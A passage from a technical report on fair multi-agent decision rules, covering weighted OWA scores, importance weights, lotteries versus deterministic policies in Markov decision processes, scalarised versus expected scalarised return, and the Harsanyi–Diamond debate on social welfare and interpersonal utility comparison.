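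Llamazares examines three alternatives and finds faults in each. One multiplies each value by its agent's importance before taking the OWA, and can return 8 when every value is 10. Another takes a fixed mixture of the weighted mean and the OWA, so it doesn't reduce to one when the other's weights are all equal. The last multiplies each agent's two weights together and rescales the products to add up to 1. When one value rises from 5.8 to 10 and the others stay the same, this average falls from 5.57 to 5.5. A rule with that fault could prefer a policy that is worse for one agent and better for none. WOWA can't do this if all its weights are positive, because raising any agent's value then always raises the score.

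### Seven plans and six criteria

*WOWA Enhancement of the Preference Modeling in the Reference Point Method* (Ogryczak, 2008) compares seven plans by their shortfalls on six criteria. A shortfall of 0 means the plan reaches the level the planner wants, and 1 means it only just reaches the level the planner requires. Plans S1 to S5 each have a shortfall of 0.9 on the sixth criterion and on one of the first five, and 0 on the rest. Plan S6 has a shortfall of 0.2 on each of the first five and 0.9 on the sixth. Plan S7 has shortfalls of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

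The table gives the scores with rank weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02). The last two columns use importance weights of (4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1)/12 and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7)/12.

| Plan | Largest shortfall | Sum | OWA | WOWA, early criteria important | WOWA, sixth criterion important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.675 | 0.743 | 0.855 |
| S2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.855 |
| S3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.675 | 0.563 | 0.855 |
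| S4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 0.855 |
| S5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 0.855 |
| S6 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.848 |
| S7 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.850 | 0.882 | 0.688 |

(Ogryczak prints 0.895 as the OWA of S7, but his own weights and shortfalls give 0.85. The choice is the same either way.)

As in Ogryczak's other example with six criteria, the augmented min-max rule picks one of the plans S1 to S5, which fall far short on two targets, and the OWA picks S6. WOWA also picks S6 when the first few criteria matter most, and its scores now separate S1 to S5 by which targets they miss.

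When the sixth criterion has 7/12 of the importance, WOWA picks S7, the only plan that does well on that criterion. If the other five criteria are equally important, WOWA switches from S6 to S7 when the sixth criterion's importance passes 5/12. S7 has three shortfalls of 0.9 and the largest sum of any plan, so the planner needs a good reason to give one criterion that much importance.

### Why not just multiply an agent's regrets?

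The weights in the Tchebycheff function also favour some agents, by multiplying their regrets. This method and WOWA can select different policies. Suppose two agents have regrets of (3, 4) under policy X and (2, 5) under policy Y, and the planner wants the first agent to count double. Doubling the first agent's regrets gives (6, 4) for X and (4, 5) for Y, so minimax regret selects Y, whose largest weighted regret is 5 rather than 6. WOWA with rank weights (1, 0) and importance weights (2/3, 1/3) gives X a score of 3.67 and Y a score of 4, and selects X because its score is lower.

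Multiplying an agent's regret changes how badly off the agent appears to be. After doubling, the first agent's regret of 3 counts as 6, which makes it the worst off under X. WOWA leaves the regret at 3 but counts the agent as two people. The second agent is then still the worst off under both policies, and it is worse off under Y than under X. WOWA picks Y only if the first agent's importance is above 3/4.

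This example also shows the problem that Llamazares noticed. Rank weights of (1, 0) should count only the larger regret, which would give X a score of 4, but X scores 3.67. These rank weights count the worse-off half of the total importance. The second agent holds only a third of the importance, so the rest of that half comes from the first agent, whose regret is smaller.

The choice between the two methods matters even more when the controller can use lotteries. If every agent has the same regret, WOWA equals that regret whatever the importance weights are. On the menu, all four sets of importance weights in the earlier table select the lottery between A and C that leaves every agent 2.55 short of its ideal. If the controller instead uses minimax regret and doubles the first agent's regrets, it selects the lottery with probability 8/15 on A, which gives regrets of about (1.87, 1.87, 3.73).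 The first agent then has half the third agent's regret. The second agent benefits equally, although its regrets were not doubled, because A serves both agents.

Importance weights can still change the lottery if they are extreme enough. Suppose the first two agents are equally important. When the third agent's importance falls below about 0.2, WOWA jumps from equal regrets to A, which gives the third agent all the regret. When it rises above about 0.63, WOWA jumps to C. Between these limits, importance has no effect. A planner who wants gradual control over the agents' shares will therefore find rescaling easier to use.

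Multiplying an agent's regrets by a larger number helps it, but multiplying its values by a larger number under max-min hurts it, because the agent looks better off than it is and the rule gives it less. A larger importance weight helps the agent whether the rule uses values or regrets.

### Shortfalls from reference levels

Ogryczak developed WOWA scores as part of the reference-point tradition. In his 2008 method, the planner sets a required level and a wanted level for each criterion. The method first minimises the WOWA of the shortfalls below the required levels. Among the plans that tie, it then minimises the WOWA of the shortfalls below the wanted levels, and finally it rewards any surplus.

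This order gives some protection to agents with little importance. Ogryczak proves that, for all positive rank and importance weights, the method chooses a plan that meets all the required levels if any feasible plan does. Importance then affects only what agents get above those levels. The protection is weak if the required levels are low, and it lapses if no plan can meet them all.

In *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013) apply WOWA to sequential decisions. They minimise the WOWA of the agents' shortfalls from their reference levels, which adds importance weights to their earlier work on ordered weighted regret. The best policy can depend on the starting state, and the usual step-by-step method for MDPs fails, so they solve the problem as a linear program.

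For shortfalls, such a program needs only a small change to the one for an OWA. With decreasing rank weights and a reference level Iᵢ for each agent, the planner solves

minimise Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁)(k tₖ + n Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢₖ), with wₙ₊₁ = 0,

subject to tₖ + dᵢₖ ≥ Iᵢ − vᵢ and dᵢₖ ≥ 0 for every i and k, together with the bookkeeping constraints on the state-action frequencies.

Each excess dᵢₖ is now multiplied by npᵢ, which is 1 when the agents are equally important. The number of variables and constraints stays the same, so unequal claims make the problem almost no harder to solve. Copying the agents in proportion to their importance instead could make it far larger. Three agents with importance weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 would require 100 copies in total.

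Ogryczak and colleagues tested the method on steering an autonomous agent and on an inventory problem. The tests show that the method is practical, but not which importance weights a planner should use.

### Learning policies that give some users priority

*Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) applies WOWA to systems that learn by trial and error. It adapts the three learning algorithms that Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had trained on the generalised Gini function, replacing that objective with WOWA. In its main example, a service provider's higher-paying users are entitled to better service, while users who pay the same should get the same treatment.

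New versions of DQN improve on the earlier one. One records the rewards each user has received so far, so that it can make up for earlier unfairness. Another also solves a small linear program at each step to find the best probabilities for its actions, instead of always taking a single action. On the problem of balancing sea otters and abalone, each change nearly always raised the average density and made the two species' densities more equal.

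In the main test on that problem, the otters had an importance of 0.9. All the algorithms trained on WOWA had higher WOWA scores than the versions trained on total reward or the generalised Gini function, which mainly confirms that the training worked. The densities were also more equal, and one algorithm came close to balancing them. But with importance weights this unequal, the rank weights hardly matter. If the rank weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the otters' final weight is 0.93 when they are worse off than the abalone and 0.87 when they are better off. The rule is then almost a weighted sum that strongly favours otters. The result looks balanced because the environment strongly favours abalone. Yu and colleagues point out that the densities may not be directly comparable and that unequal importance can correct for advantages the environment gives, but correcting for such advantages is a different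 purpose from recognising a larger claim.

Giving one agent priority can also help others. In the traffic test, the researchers varied the importance of cars from the north and divided the rest equally among the other three directions. Directions with more importance had shorter waits, but cars from the south waited about as long as cars from the north, because the signal phases serve both together. In the test with 16 computers sharing bandwidth, one computer had an importance of 1/4 and the others 1/20 each. Bandwidth was more equal among those 15 computers than under the standard algorithms. The smallest and largest bandwidths were both lower, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the extra weight on the first computer.

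*Fair deep reinforcement learning with preferential treatment* (2023), by the same three researchers, proves a bound on the loss from training on discounted rewards when the planner cares about the average reward per step. The bound supports using standard learning algorithms for such problems. *From Fair Solutions to Compromise Solutions in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Siddique and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound for a broader family of concave functions. This family covers fairness among users, including users with different entitlements, and compromise among one person's criteria.

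### Which transfers still count as improvements

A larger claim for one agent conflicts with the principle that every Pigou-Dalton transfer is an improvement. Yu and colleagues use an example with rank weights (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and importance weights (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), applied to values. The vector (10, 5, 15) scores 9.17. Moving one unit from the first agent to the second gives (9, 6, 15), which is more equal but scores only 8.75 because the first agent's importance outweighs the second agent's worse position.

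When two agents are equally important, however, a transfer that makes them more equal never lowers the score, provided the rank weights are decreasing. For example, moving seven units from the third agent to the second gives (10, 12, 8) and raises the score to 9.67. The score may also stay the same, because the curve is made of straight lines. With rank weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and importance weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the vectors (10, 1, 5) and (10, 3, 3) both score 7.48, although the second treats the two equally important agents more equally. Their combined importance is only 0.2, which falls within the first third of the curve, where the slope is constant. A curve that bends everywhere would reward the transfer, but the linear program would no longer represent it exactly.

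A more general transfer principle also holds. With decreasing rank weights, the score never falls when a better-off agent gives up an amount divided by its own importance and a worse-off agent gains the same amount divided by its own importance, provided their order does not change. In the example, the first agent has four times the second's importance, so it can give up one unit for every four that the second gains. The result, (9, 9, 15), scores 9.5. If the first agent represents four people who each give up one unit, this is an ordinary transfer. If it is one person with a strong claim, three of the four units gained are not taken from anyone, so the principle gives little guidance on redistributing a fixed amount.

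### What could justify a larger claim

The case for importance weights is strongest when an agent stands for a group whose members all get the same result. Forty employees in one office share its temperature, so counting the office forty times gives an ordered average over people. Importance weights can also stop a tenant from gaining influence by dividing its lease in two, which is possible under plain OWA. Under WOWA, the two halves share the original importance, and the score doesn't change as long as the planner keeps the same curve instead of drawing a new one for the larger number of agents.

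In *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*, the economist Hervé Moulin discusses two other grounds for a larger claim. One is reward for what people contribute, and the other is rights unrelated to how they use the resource. Reward is hard to apply when people's efforts affect each other. In Moulin's example of fishing in a shared lake, no one can cleanly separate the results of one person's labour from another's. A controller that serves everyone at once faces the same difficulty. Rights set in advance, such as a contract for priority service, are easier to apply because the planner can look them up.

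Agreeing that an agent has a larger claim doesn't settle how much it should get. Ogryczak, Hurkała and Śliwiński, in *Importance weighted max-min fairness and related compensatory models for network resource allocation*, consider a network of two links in a row, with capacities of 2 and 3. The first two demands use one link each, and the third uses both. Leximin gives the demands (1, 2, 1). To give the third demand double importance, they treat it as two separate demands. Each copy gets 2/3, so the third demand gets 4/3, and the allocation becomes (2/3, 5/3, 4/3).

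WOWA gives an agent double importance by counting its result twice, not by adding up two shares. With rank weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and double importance for the third demand, the best allocation is still (1, 2, 1). A planner who thinks of the third demand as two people sharing one connection has no reason to give it more than the others, but a customer who has paid for two connections would expect 4/3 and could reasonably complain.

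Importance weights don't suit unequal need either. If each degree of overheating harms one tenant twice as much as the others, that tenant is worse off at the same temperature, and the planner should rescale that tenant's regrets before sorting them. There are similar disagreements about what entitlements imply in research on allocating indivisible items. *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2024) studies families of fairness conditions for people with unequal entitlements and shows that each condition can always be met, but any two may conflict.

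## Why does a balanced objective call for lotteries and depend on the starting state?

As earlier sections found, minimax regret, the augmented Tchebycheff function with equal weights, and ordered weighted regret with rank weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) all choose the same lottery from the four-policy menu, with probability 4/11 on A and 7/11 on C. The first two agents fall 4 short of their ideals under C, so each expects a regret of 7/11 × 4 = 28/11, or about 2.55. The third agent falls 7 short under A and has no regret under C, so it expects the same regret, 4/11 × 7 = 28/11. Without lotteries, the controller can do no better than C or D, and each leaves some agent 4 short.

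A weighted average of the regrets shows that no other lottery does as well. With weights of 7/22, 7/22 and 8/22 on the three agents, the average is 28/11 for A and for C, 32/11 for B and 65/22 for D. Any lottery therefore has an average of at least 28/11, so its largest regret is also at least 28/11. Ordered weighted regret is the largest average that can be produced by assigning the rank weights to the agents in any order. The weights 7/22, 7/22 and 8/22 are a mixture of such assignments, so ordered weighted regret can't fall below 28/11 either.

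These rank weights select policy D when the controller must pick a single policy. When lotteries are allowed, they no longer select D, because a lottery over the other three policies dominates it. Max-min still picks B, which gives every agent 7, while the lottery gives the third agent an expected value of only 5.45.

A lottery between A and C scores better under the three regret rules because the two are lopsided in opposite directions. Under a rule that rewards balance, the average of two lopsided outcomes can score better than either, which never happens under a weighted sum.

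The controller needs little randomness even in a large problem. The first section counted constraints to show that an ordinary linear program has a deterministic optimum. The program for minimax regret adds one constraint per agent and one variable, the largest regret. With n agents, some optimal policy therefore uses at most n − 1 actions beyond one per state, across the whole problem. With two agents, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

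### What agents expect and what they get

The lottery equalizes the agents' expected regrets. But the controller draws only once, and the third agent then keeps either 8 or 1. An agent left with 1 could fairly object that having had a good chance of 8 doesn't help it now.

The objection is about whether the planner should score the agents' expected values, as we have done so far with the rules on the menu, or score each possible result and average the scores, as the adapted DQN in the section on rank weights does. The two methods give the same score to any option that involves no chance, but different scores to the lottery.

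| Option | Smallest expected value | Expected smallest value | Largest expected regret | Expected largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Lottery between A and C | 5.45 | 4.18 | 2.55 | 5.09 |

The smallest value is 6 if the draw is C and 1 if it is A, so its expected value is 7/11 × 6 + 4/11 × 1 = 46/11, or about 4.18, against 7 for B. The lottery's regret also goes from the lowest in the table to one of the highest. When the planner averages the scores of the policies in a lottery, the lottery can't beat the best of them, so randomizing doesn't help. D is then the best choice again, with an ordered weighted regret of 3.5, against 3.6 for C and an average of 3.82 for the lottery.

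### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's reply

Economists had a version of this dispute long before anyone applied it to controllers. It began with a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Epstein and Segal (1992) restate it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, the theorem assumes that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is (Pareto indifference). Society's score must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If society also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, the weights can all be positive.

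Expected utility requires society's score for a lottery to be the average of its scores for the possible outcomes. Pareto indifference requires the score to depend only on each individual's expected utility. Together, these conditions imply that the score of an average of utility vectors equals the average of their scores. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, has that property.

A planner who wants balance must therefore drop one of the assumptions. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* describes this as a choice between rationality and Pareto. Rules that score expected values respect what each agent expects, but they don't treat lotteries as expected utility theory requires. Rules that average the scores of outcomes do meet that requirement, but they can override a preference that all the agents share. Suppose the options are (4, 4) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and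 (0, 10). Both agents expect 5 from the toss and so prefer it, but its expected smallest value is 0, so a planner who maximises the expected smallest value chooses (4, 4).

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, attacked the assumption that society's preferences follow expected utility theory. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and can either give it to the first of two identical people or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If society is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), expected utility theory implies that it is also indifferent between the two policies, because each one ends with exactly one person holding the good. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

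Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend this preference as a concern for how chances are shared out. They suggest that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good, so that giving two people a half chance each is better than giving one of them the good for certain and the other no chance. They think this preference is rationally permissible but not required.

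Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people acting for society should, if anything, follow "higher standards of rationality" than they do in their own affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) reports this reply and the economist Amartya Sen's rejoinder that higher standards needn't include the axiom in dispute. The paper adds that someone acting for society would reasonably be more careful than usual, which Harsanyi's assumption rules out by giving society the same attitude to risk as its members.

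*Rational Bargaining* (2026) tests the preference for lotteries by asking how large a risk of destroying a good a planner should accept in order to toss a coin for it. With probability c the procedure destroys the good, and otherwise it gives the good to either of two people with equal chance. The paper is sceptical that chance has value here, because only one person can have the good in the end. The rules in this report give definite answers when applied to expected values. Giving the good away outright leaves one person with 0, while the toss gives each an expected value of (1 − c)/2. Max-min therefore selects the toss for any c below 1, even 0.99. The generalised Gini function with weights 2/3 and 1/3 gives the outright gift a value of 1/3, so it selects the toss for any c below 1/3. A weighted sum with equal weights ranks the toss below the gift whenever c is above 0. A planner who finds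 the max-min answer absurd has a reason to doubt max-min on expected values, though not necessarily to doubt Diamond's example, in which the toss carries no risk of destroying the good.

Epstein and Segal agree with Diamond and replace the assumption that society follows expected utility with two conditions. Both apply to pairs of lotteries that are equally good for society. The first, which is weaker than the axiom it replaces, requires that mixing the two lotteries in proportions 1/3 and 2/3 be as good as mixing them in proportions 2/3 and 1/3. The second, which contradicts expected utility, requires that an equal mixture be strictly better than either lottery if some individuals prefer one and some prefer the other. With continuity and a strong Pareto condition, these imply that society's score is a quadratic function of expected utilities. For two agents with positive expected values,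 the product of those values is an example.

The generalised Gini function doesn't meet either condition. With weights 2/3 and 1/3, (1, 4), (2, 2) and their equal mixture, (1.5, 3), all score 2. The function prefers a mixture only when the two outcomes rank the agents differently, so it supports Diamond's view in the original example but not in all cases where people's interests conflict.

### Two criteria with similar names

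Reinforcement learning researchers call the two methods scalarised expected return (SER), which scores the expected values, and expected scalarised return (ESR), which averages the scores of single runs. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a small game where the score is the product of two totals. One policy always produces totals of (5, 5). Another produces (11, 0) or (0, 11) with equal chance. Under SER the second policy scores higher, 30.25 to 25, because its expected totals are (5.5, 5.5). Under ESR it scores 0 to the first policy's 25, because one of its totals is zero in every run.

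They argue for ESR when each run has to be fair. Their example is a group of power plants that supply different districts of a city, where residents expect adequate service every day and won't accept service that is fair only on average. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, say that SER makes sense for decisions that repeat. The decision in the menu does not repeat. The process stays where the first draw puts it, so the third agent never gets the average of 8 and 1.

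Running a policy repeatedly justifies SER only if the same agents are present each time and can wait their turn. SER may therefore suit a thermostat that favours a different tenant each day, but it does not suit an emergency dispatcher who handles each caller once.

Work on SER continues, partly because it leads to convex programs. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) maximises a concave score of expected returns over the state-action frequencies, using only recorded data. One test used 300 recorded runs of a controller that moved at random through a grid of four rooms with three goals, one for each objective. A policy trained on these recordings to maximise the total expected return reached 0.086, with a Jain index of 0.500, where 1 means all the returns are equal. A policy trained to maximise the product of the expected returns had a slightly lower total, 0.082, and an index of 0.996.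 The index compares average returns, so it doesn't show how equal the returns were in any single run.

### A plan that its own planner would revise

When a problem has more than one step, scoring expected values can also make the best policy depend on the starting state. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng illustrated this in 2011 with two states and two agents. In state 1, action a gives the agents rewards (2, 0) and action b gives (0, 4). Both actions lead to state 2, where the process stays. There, a gives (0, 2) and b gives (1, 1) at every step. The discount factor is 0.5, and the planner minimises ordered weighted regret with rank weights (0.9, 0.1).

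From state 1, agent 1 can get a total of at most 3 and agent 2 a total of at most 6. The table shows the plans that involve no chance and always take the same action in state 2.

| Plan from state 1 | Values | Regrets | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then always a | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | 3.7 |
| a, then always b | (3, 1) | (0, 5) | 4.5 |
| b, then always a | (0, 6) | (3, 0) | 2.7 |
| b, then always b | (1, 5) | (2, 1) | 1.9 |

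A lottery improves on all four. The best plan plays a with probability 1/6 in state 1 and always plays b in state 2. Agent 1 then expects a regret of 5/6 × 2 = 5/3, and agent 2 expects 1/6 × 5 + 5/6 × 1 = 5/3, so the score is about 1.67.

If the process starts in state 2 instead, the ideals are 2 and 4. Always playing action a gives regrets of (2, 0), always playing action b gives (0, 2), and each scores 1.8. An equal mixture of the two gives both agents a regret of 1 and scores 1, which is the best possible. The best policy from state 1, however, plays only b in state 2, so a planner who starts in state 1 and solves the problem afresh on reaching state 2 would abandon the original plan.

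How much is lost depends on how the planner deals with this. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three kinds of chooser, and the example gives a value for each.

- A **myopic** planner adopts the best plan in state 1 and changes it on arrival. Seen from state 1, the expected regrets become 13/6 and 7/6, and the score is 2.07.
- A **sophisticated** planner foresees the equal mixture in state 2 and takes it as given. The best response is to play a with probability 1/3 in state 1, which leaves both agents with an expected regret of 11/6, or 1.83.
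- A **resolute** planner keeps to the original plan and scores 1.67.

According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires the sophisticated approach. The resolute planner gets the best score but must reject the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. This is hard to accept if the draw in state 1 is a, because agent 2 then gets nothing from the first step and the plan continues with b, the worse action for agent 2. That run ends with regrets of (0, 5) when (1, 4) was available.

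Bradley and Stefánsson reply that chances can matter in themselves. In Diamond's example, a planner who tosses the coin and sees the first person win has no reason to toss again, because the second person has already had a fair chance. On this view, the past toss remains relevant because it is part of how the planner has treated both people.

Laboratory evidence suggests that many people do revise their plans. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found that people most commonly chose the option with fair chances at first, then switched to the one with the fairer result once some of the uncertainty was gone. They tested whether these people were being inconsistent by offering them ways to commit in advance and asking them to plan for each contingency. The results strongly supported the explanation that people are consistent over time but don't judge options by consequences alone. A planner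 could thus revise the plan in state 2 deliberately, but the score in state 1 would then wrongly describe what the planner wants.

### Why value iteration fails

Value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, keeps one best value for each state and repeatedly updates it by choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. It relies on the Bellman principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the process has reached. This is true with a single reward because the reward already earned adds the same amount to every continuation and so can't change how they rank.

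In the two-state example, the better continuation in state 2 depends on the action taken in state 1. After a in state 1, continuing with a scores 3.7 and continuing with b scores 4.5, so a is better. After b in state 1, continuing with a scores 2.7 and continuing with b scores 1.9, so b is better. State 2 and everything that can happen from it are identical in both cases. The cases differ in which agent is behind, and that agent gets the largest rank weight. A method that stores only one best continuation per state will therefore sometimes store the wrong one.

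A backward method that allowed mixtures would fix the equal mixture in state 2 and then choose the best first step. This would give the sophisticated planner's solution, which scores 1.83. The method would miss the best plan from state 1 because that plan needs "always b", which it would already have discarded.

The linear program avoids the problem because it chooses the state-action frequencies for all states together. For a start in state 1, it finds a frequency of 1/6 for a and 5/6 for b in state 1, and 0 for a and 1 for b in state 2. It scores both agents' expected totals once, for the whole plan, so it does not depend on the second part of the plan being optimal by itself. The bookkeeping constraints include the starting probabilities, so a different start can lead to a different solution.

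Perny and Weng had the same difficulty with the augmented Tchebycheff function. They put probability 1 on the starting state when the planner knows it, and otherwise suggest a uniform distribution over the possible starting states. If the process in the example is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy always plays b in state 1 and plays a with probability 1/6 in state 2. Both agents then have an expected regret of 1.25, averaged over the two starts. But the regrets are (13/6, 5/6) from state 1 and (1/3, 5/3) from state 2, so a planner who wants balance from each starting state needs a separate policy for each.

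### Taking turns instead of drawing lots

Under SER, remembering past rewards gives no advantage if the controller may randomise. As the first section explained, randomised policies without memory can reach every value vector that policies that depend on the past can. A resolute planner can therefore choose one set of action probabilities for each state at the start and keep to it.

The controller can still use memory instead of chance. In state 2 of the example, it can play a once and b from then on. In every run, this gives agent 1 a total of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and agent 2 a total of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, which are the expected values of the equal mixture. If the controller tosses a coin at each step instead, the totals in a run can fall anywhere between (0, 4) and (2, 2). Taking turns therefore addresses the kind of complaint the third agent has without changing the score on expected values.

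It works only if the controller remembers whose turn it is. A controller without memory that solves the problem again at each step will choose "a now, then b for good" every time, so it will always play a and leave agent 1 with nothing. Its regrets will be (2, 0), for a score of 1.8, although each plan it adopted scored 1.

Taking turns can't always replace a lottery. For example, the first step from state 1 happens only once. If it is b, agent 1 ends at least 2 short whatever follows, and the best score without a lottery is 1.9. ESR also selects the policy with this score, which plays b throughout, because the lottery with an expected regret of 5/3 for each agent has an average score of 2.33 over its two possible runs.

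### Methods that keep track of past rewards

Under ESR, the controller has to know what each agent has already received, because the score applies to the total for the run. In an example from Siddique and colleagues' 2026 work on training one network for many weights, two agents have received (10, 0) so far, and the controller can end the run with (0, 10) or (5, 5). With rank weights (0.8, 0.2), these future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours (5, 5). But the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is the fairer choice.

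Peng and colleagues turn this into an exact method by adding the accrued rewards to the description of the state. Their value function V(s, R, t) depends on the state s, the vector R of rewards received so far and the number t of steps left. With no steps left, it equals the score W(R). Before that,

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s,a,s′) V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s,a), t − 1),

where T is the length of the run. This is an ordinary Bellman equation over a larger set of states, with one number to maximise, so working backwards is valid again. It follows that the controller never needs to randomise under ESR, provided it keeps the record of past rewards.

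The drawback is the size of that set. Peng and colleagues round the accrued rewards down to a grid, and their bound on the computing time grows with (T/α)^d for d agents, T steps and a grid spacing of α. For runs of 100 steps and a spacing of 1, this factor is 10,000 with two agents and 10 billion with five. They prove that if small changes in the totals cause only small changes in the score, a fine enough grid gets as close to the best expected score as the planner wants.

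The method was tested on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers and tries to balance trips between them. The table compares the method with the best of four others, one of which runs each queue's best policy in turn for a fixed period. The first pair of columns uses the geometric mean of the queues' totals as the score, and the second uses the smallest total.

| Queues | Geometric mean, new method | Geometric mean, best other | Smallest total, new method | Smallest total, best other |
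|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

With four or five queues, the new method was clearly better on both scores. With two queues, however, serving them in fixed turns did a third better on the smallest total. The guarantee didn't cover these runs because the grid was coarser than the proof requires. For max-min in particular, a crude rota can be hard to beat when there are few agents.

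Chouaki and colleagues apply the idea to several robots that act without a central controller. The robots deliver goods on a grid that each sees only in part, and the aim is to treat different types of household fairly. Each robot chooses its actions based on what it has seen and on the rewards that all the robots together have accrued for each type. In one task, three robots can make nine deliveries in total to three types of household. The even result (3, 3, 3) has a product of 27, while (4, 3, 2) has 24 and (4, 4, 1) has 16. The trained robots averaged 25 after discounting.

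The average score alone doesn't show that every run was fair, and fairness in every run was the reason for choosing ESR. Chouaki and colleagues conclude that the learned policies must be fair, since no uneven result exceeds 24. But if every uneven run scored 24 and every even run 27, only a third of the runs would need to be even to give an average of 25. Discounting lowers the scores, so the true share of even runs is higher, but not necessarily all of them.

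Robots in the field may not know what the others have collected. In a further test with two robots and three kinds of resource, each robot kept its own record and exchanged totals with the other when close enough to communicate. This worked somewhat less well than knowing all the accrued rewards, but better than keeping no record.

Siddique and colleagues trained one network to serve many sets of weights and compared a version that sees accrued rewards with one that doesn't. Seeing accrued rewards raised hypervolume from 2.22 to 2.34 on the species problem, from 16.92 to 20.38 on resource gathering and from 10.45 to 10.51 on advertising. Only the resource gathering gain is large compared with the variation between runs. Also allowing randomised actions raised all three scores further and gave the best version, whose results appear in the section on rank weights.

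However, they state their objective as a score of expected values, and for that objective a record can't help a controller that randomises freely. In their comparison, the record gives a gain over policies that always pick the same action in a given state. A planner who adopts such a method should therefore first decide whether the goal is fair expectations or fair individual runs, since the record is essential for fair runs but only a substitute for randomisation when the goal is fair expectations.

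## How do units and extra options change which policy is chosen?

Most of the rules so far compare the agents' utilities directly. Max-min treats the third agent's 1 under policy A as worse than the first agent's 12, and a sum adds the two. This makes sense only if the utilities share a scale, which standard utility theory doesn't guarantee.

### Why agents' rewards may not share a scale

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person's utilities represent their choices among lotteries. If utilities u fit those choices, so do a + bu for any a and any positive b, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which lottery has the higher expected utility. One tenant may score comfort from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 5, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether a point means the same to both.

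This matters to a planner who infers rewards from behaviour. *Policy Aggregation* points out that doubling an agent's rewards can change which policy has the largest total across agents but leaves that agent's own best policy unchanged, so the planner can't tell from the agent's behaviour which version is right. Adding a constant to the rewards is just as hard to detect. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.1 to an agent's reward at every step adds exactly 1 to its value under every policy.

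Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, show how units can distort an evaluation. Engineers often judge a decentralised system by dividing the best possible total payoff by the total that self-interested agents reach. In a small two-player game, changing one player's units so that their payoffs triple doesn't affect how anyone plays, but it raises this ratio from 6/4 to 13/8.

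The problem is milder when the values being balanced are criteria of one decision maker. A manager who weighs cost against delay can say how much money an hour is worth, which sets the exchange rate. Changing hours to minutes then only requires changing a weight. The manager still needs a common scale to decide which criterion is "worst off", but can base it on personal preference. When the values belong to different people, no one's choices reveal the exchange rate, so the planner has to judge it.

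### What each kind of comparison allows

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied what a planner can do with only each person's ranking of the options and no comparisons between people. He proved that, under a few mild conditions, the only possible rule follows one person's preferences whatever the others want. One of these conditions, independence, requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

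Knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help a planner who can't compare people, a point d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) credited to Sen. Under independence, the planner ranks two policies using only each person's utilities for those two. If a person's utilities are 3 and 5, changing the zero and unit can turn them into 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000, so only their order is meaningful. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that allowing comparisons between people is the most promising escape from Arrow's result.

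Suppose the planner can compare the sizes of agents' gains but not their levels, so each agent's zero is arbitrary but all agents share a unit. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) shows why this leads to the plain sum, as mentioned in the section on max-min. The proof uses an argument by John Milnor, which applies to the menu as follows.

1. B is worth (7, 7, 7) and D is worth (8, 7, 6), so both total 21. Names don't matter, so D may be rewritten as (6, 7, 8).
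2. Shifting an agent's zero doesn't matter, so the planner may subtract the same amount from that agent's value in both vectors. Subtracting 6, 7 and 7 from the three agents leaves (1, 0, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for D.
3. These are the same values in a different order, so B and D must tie.

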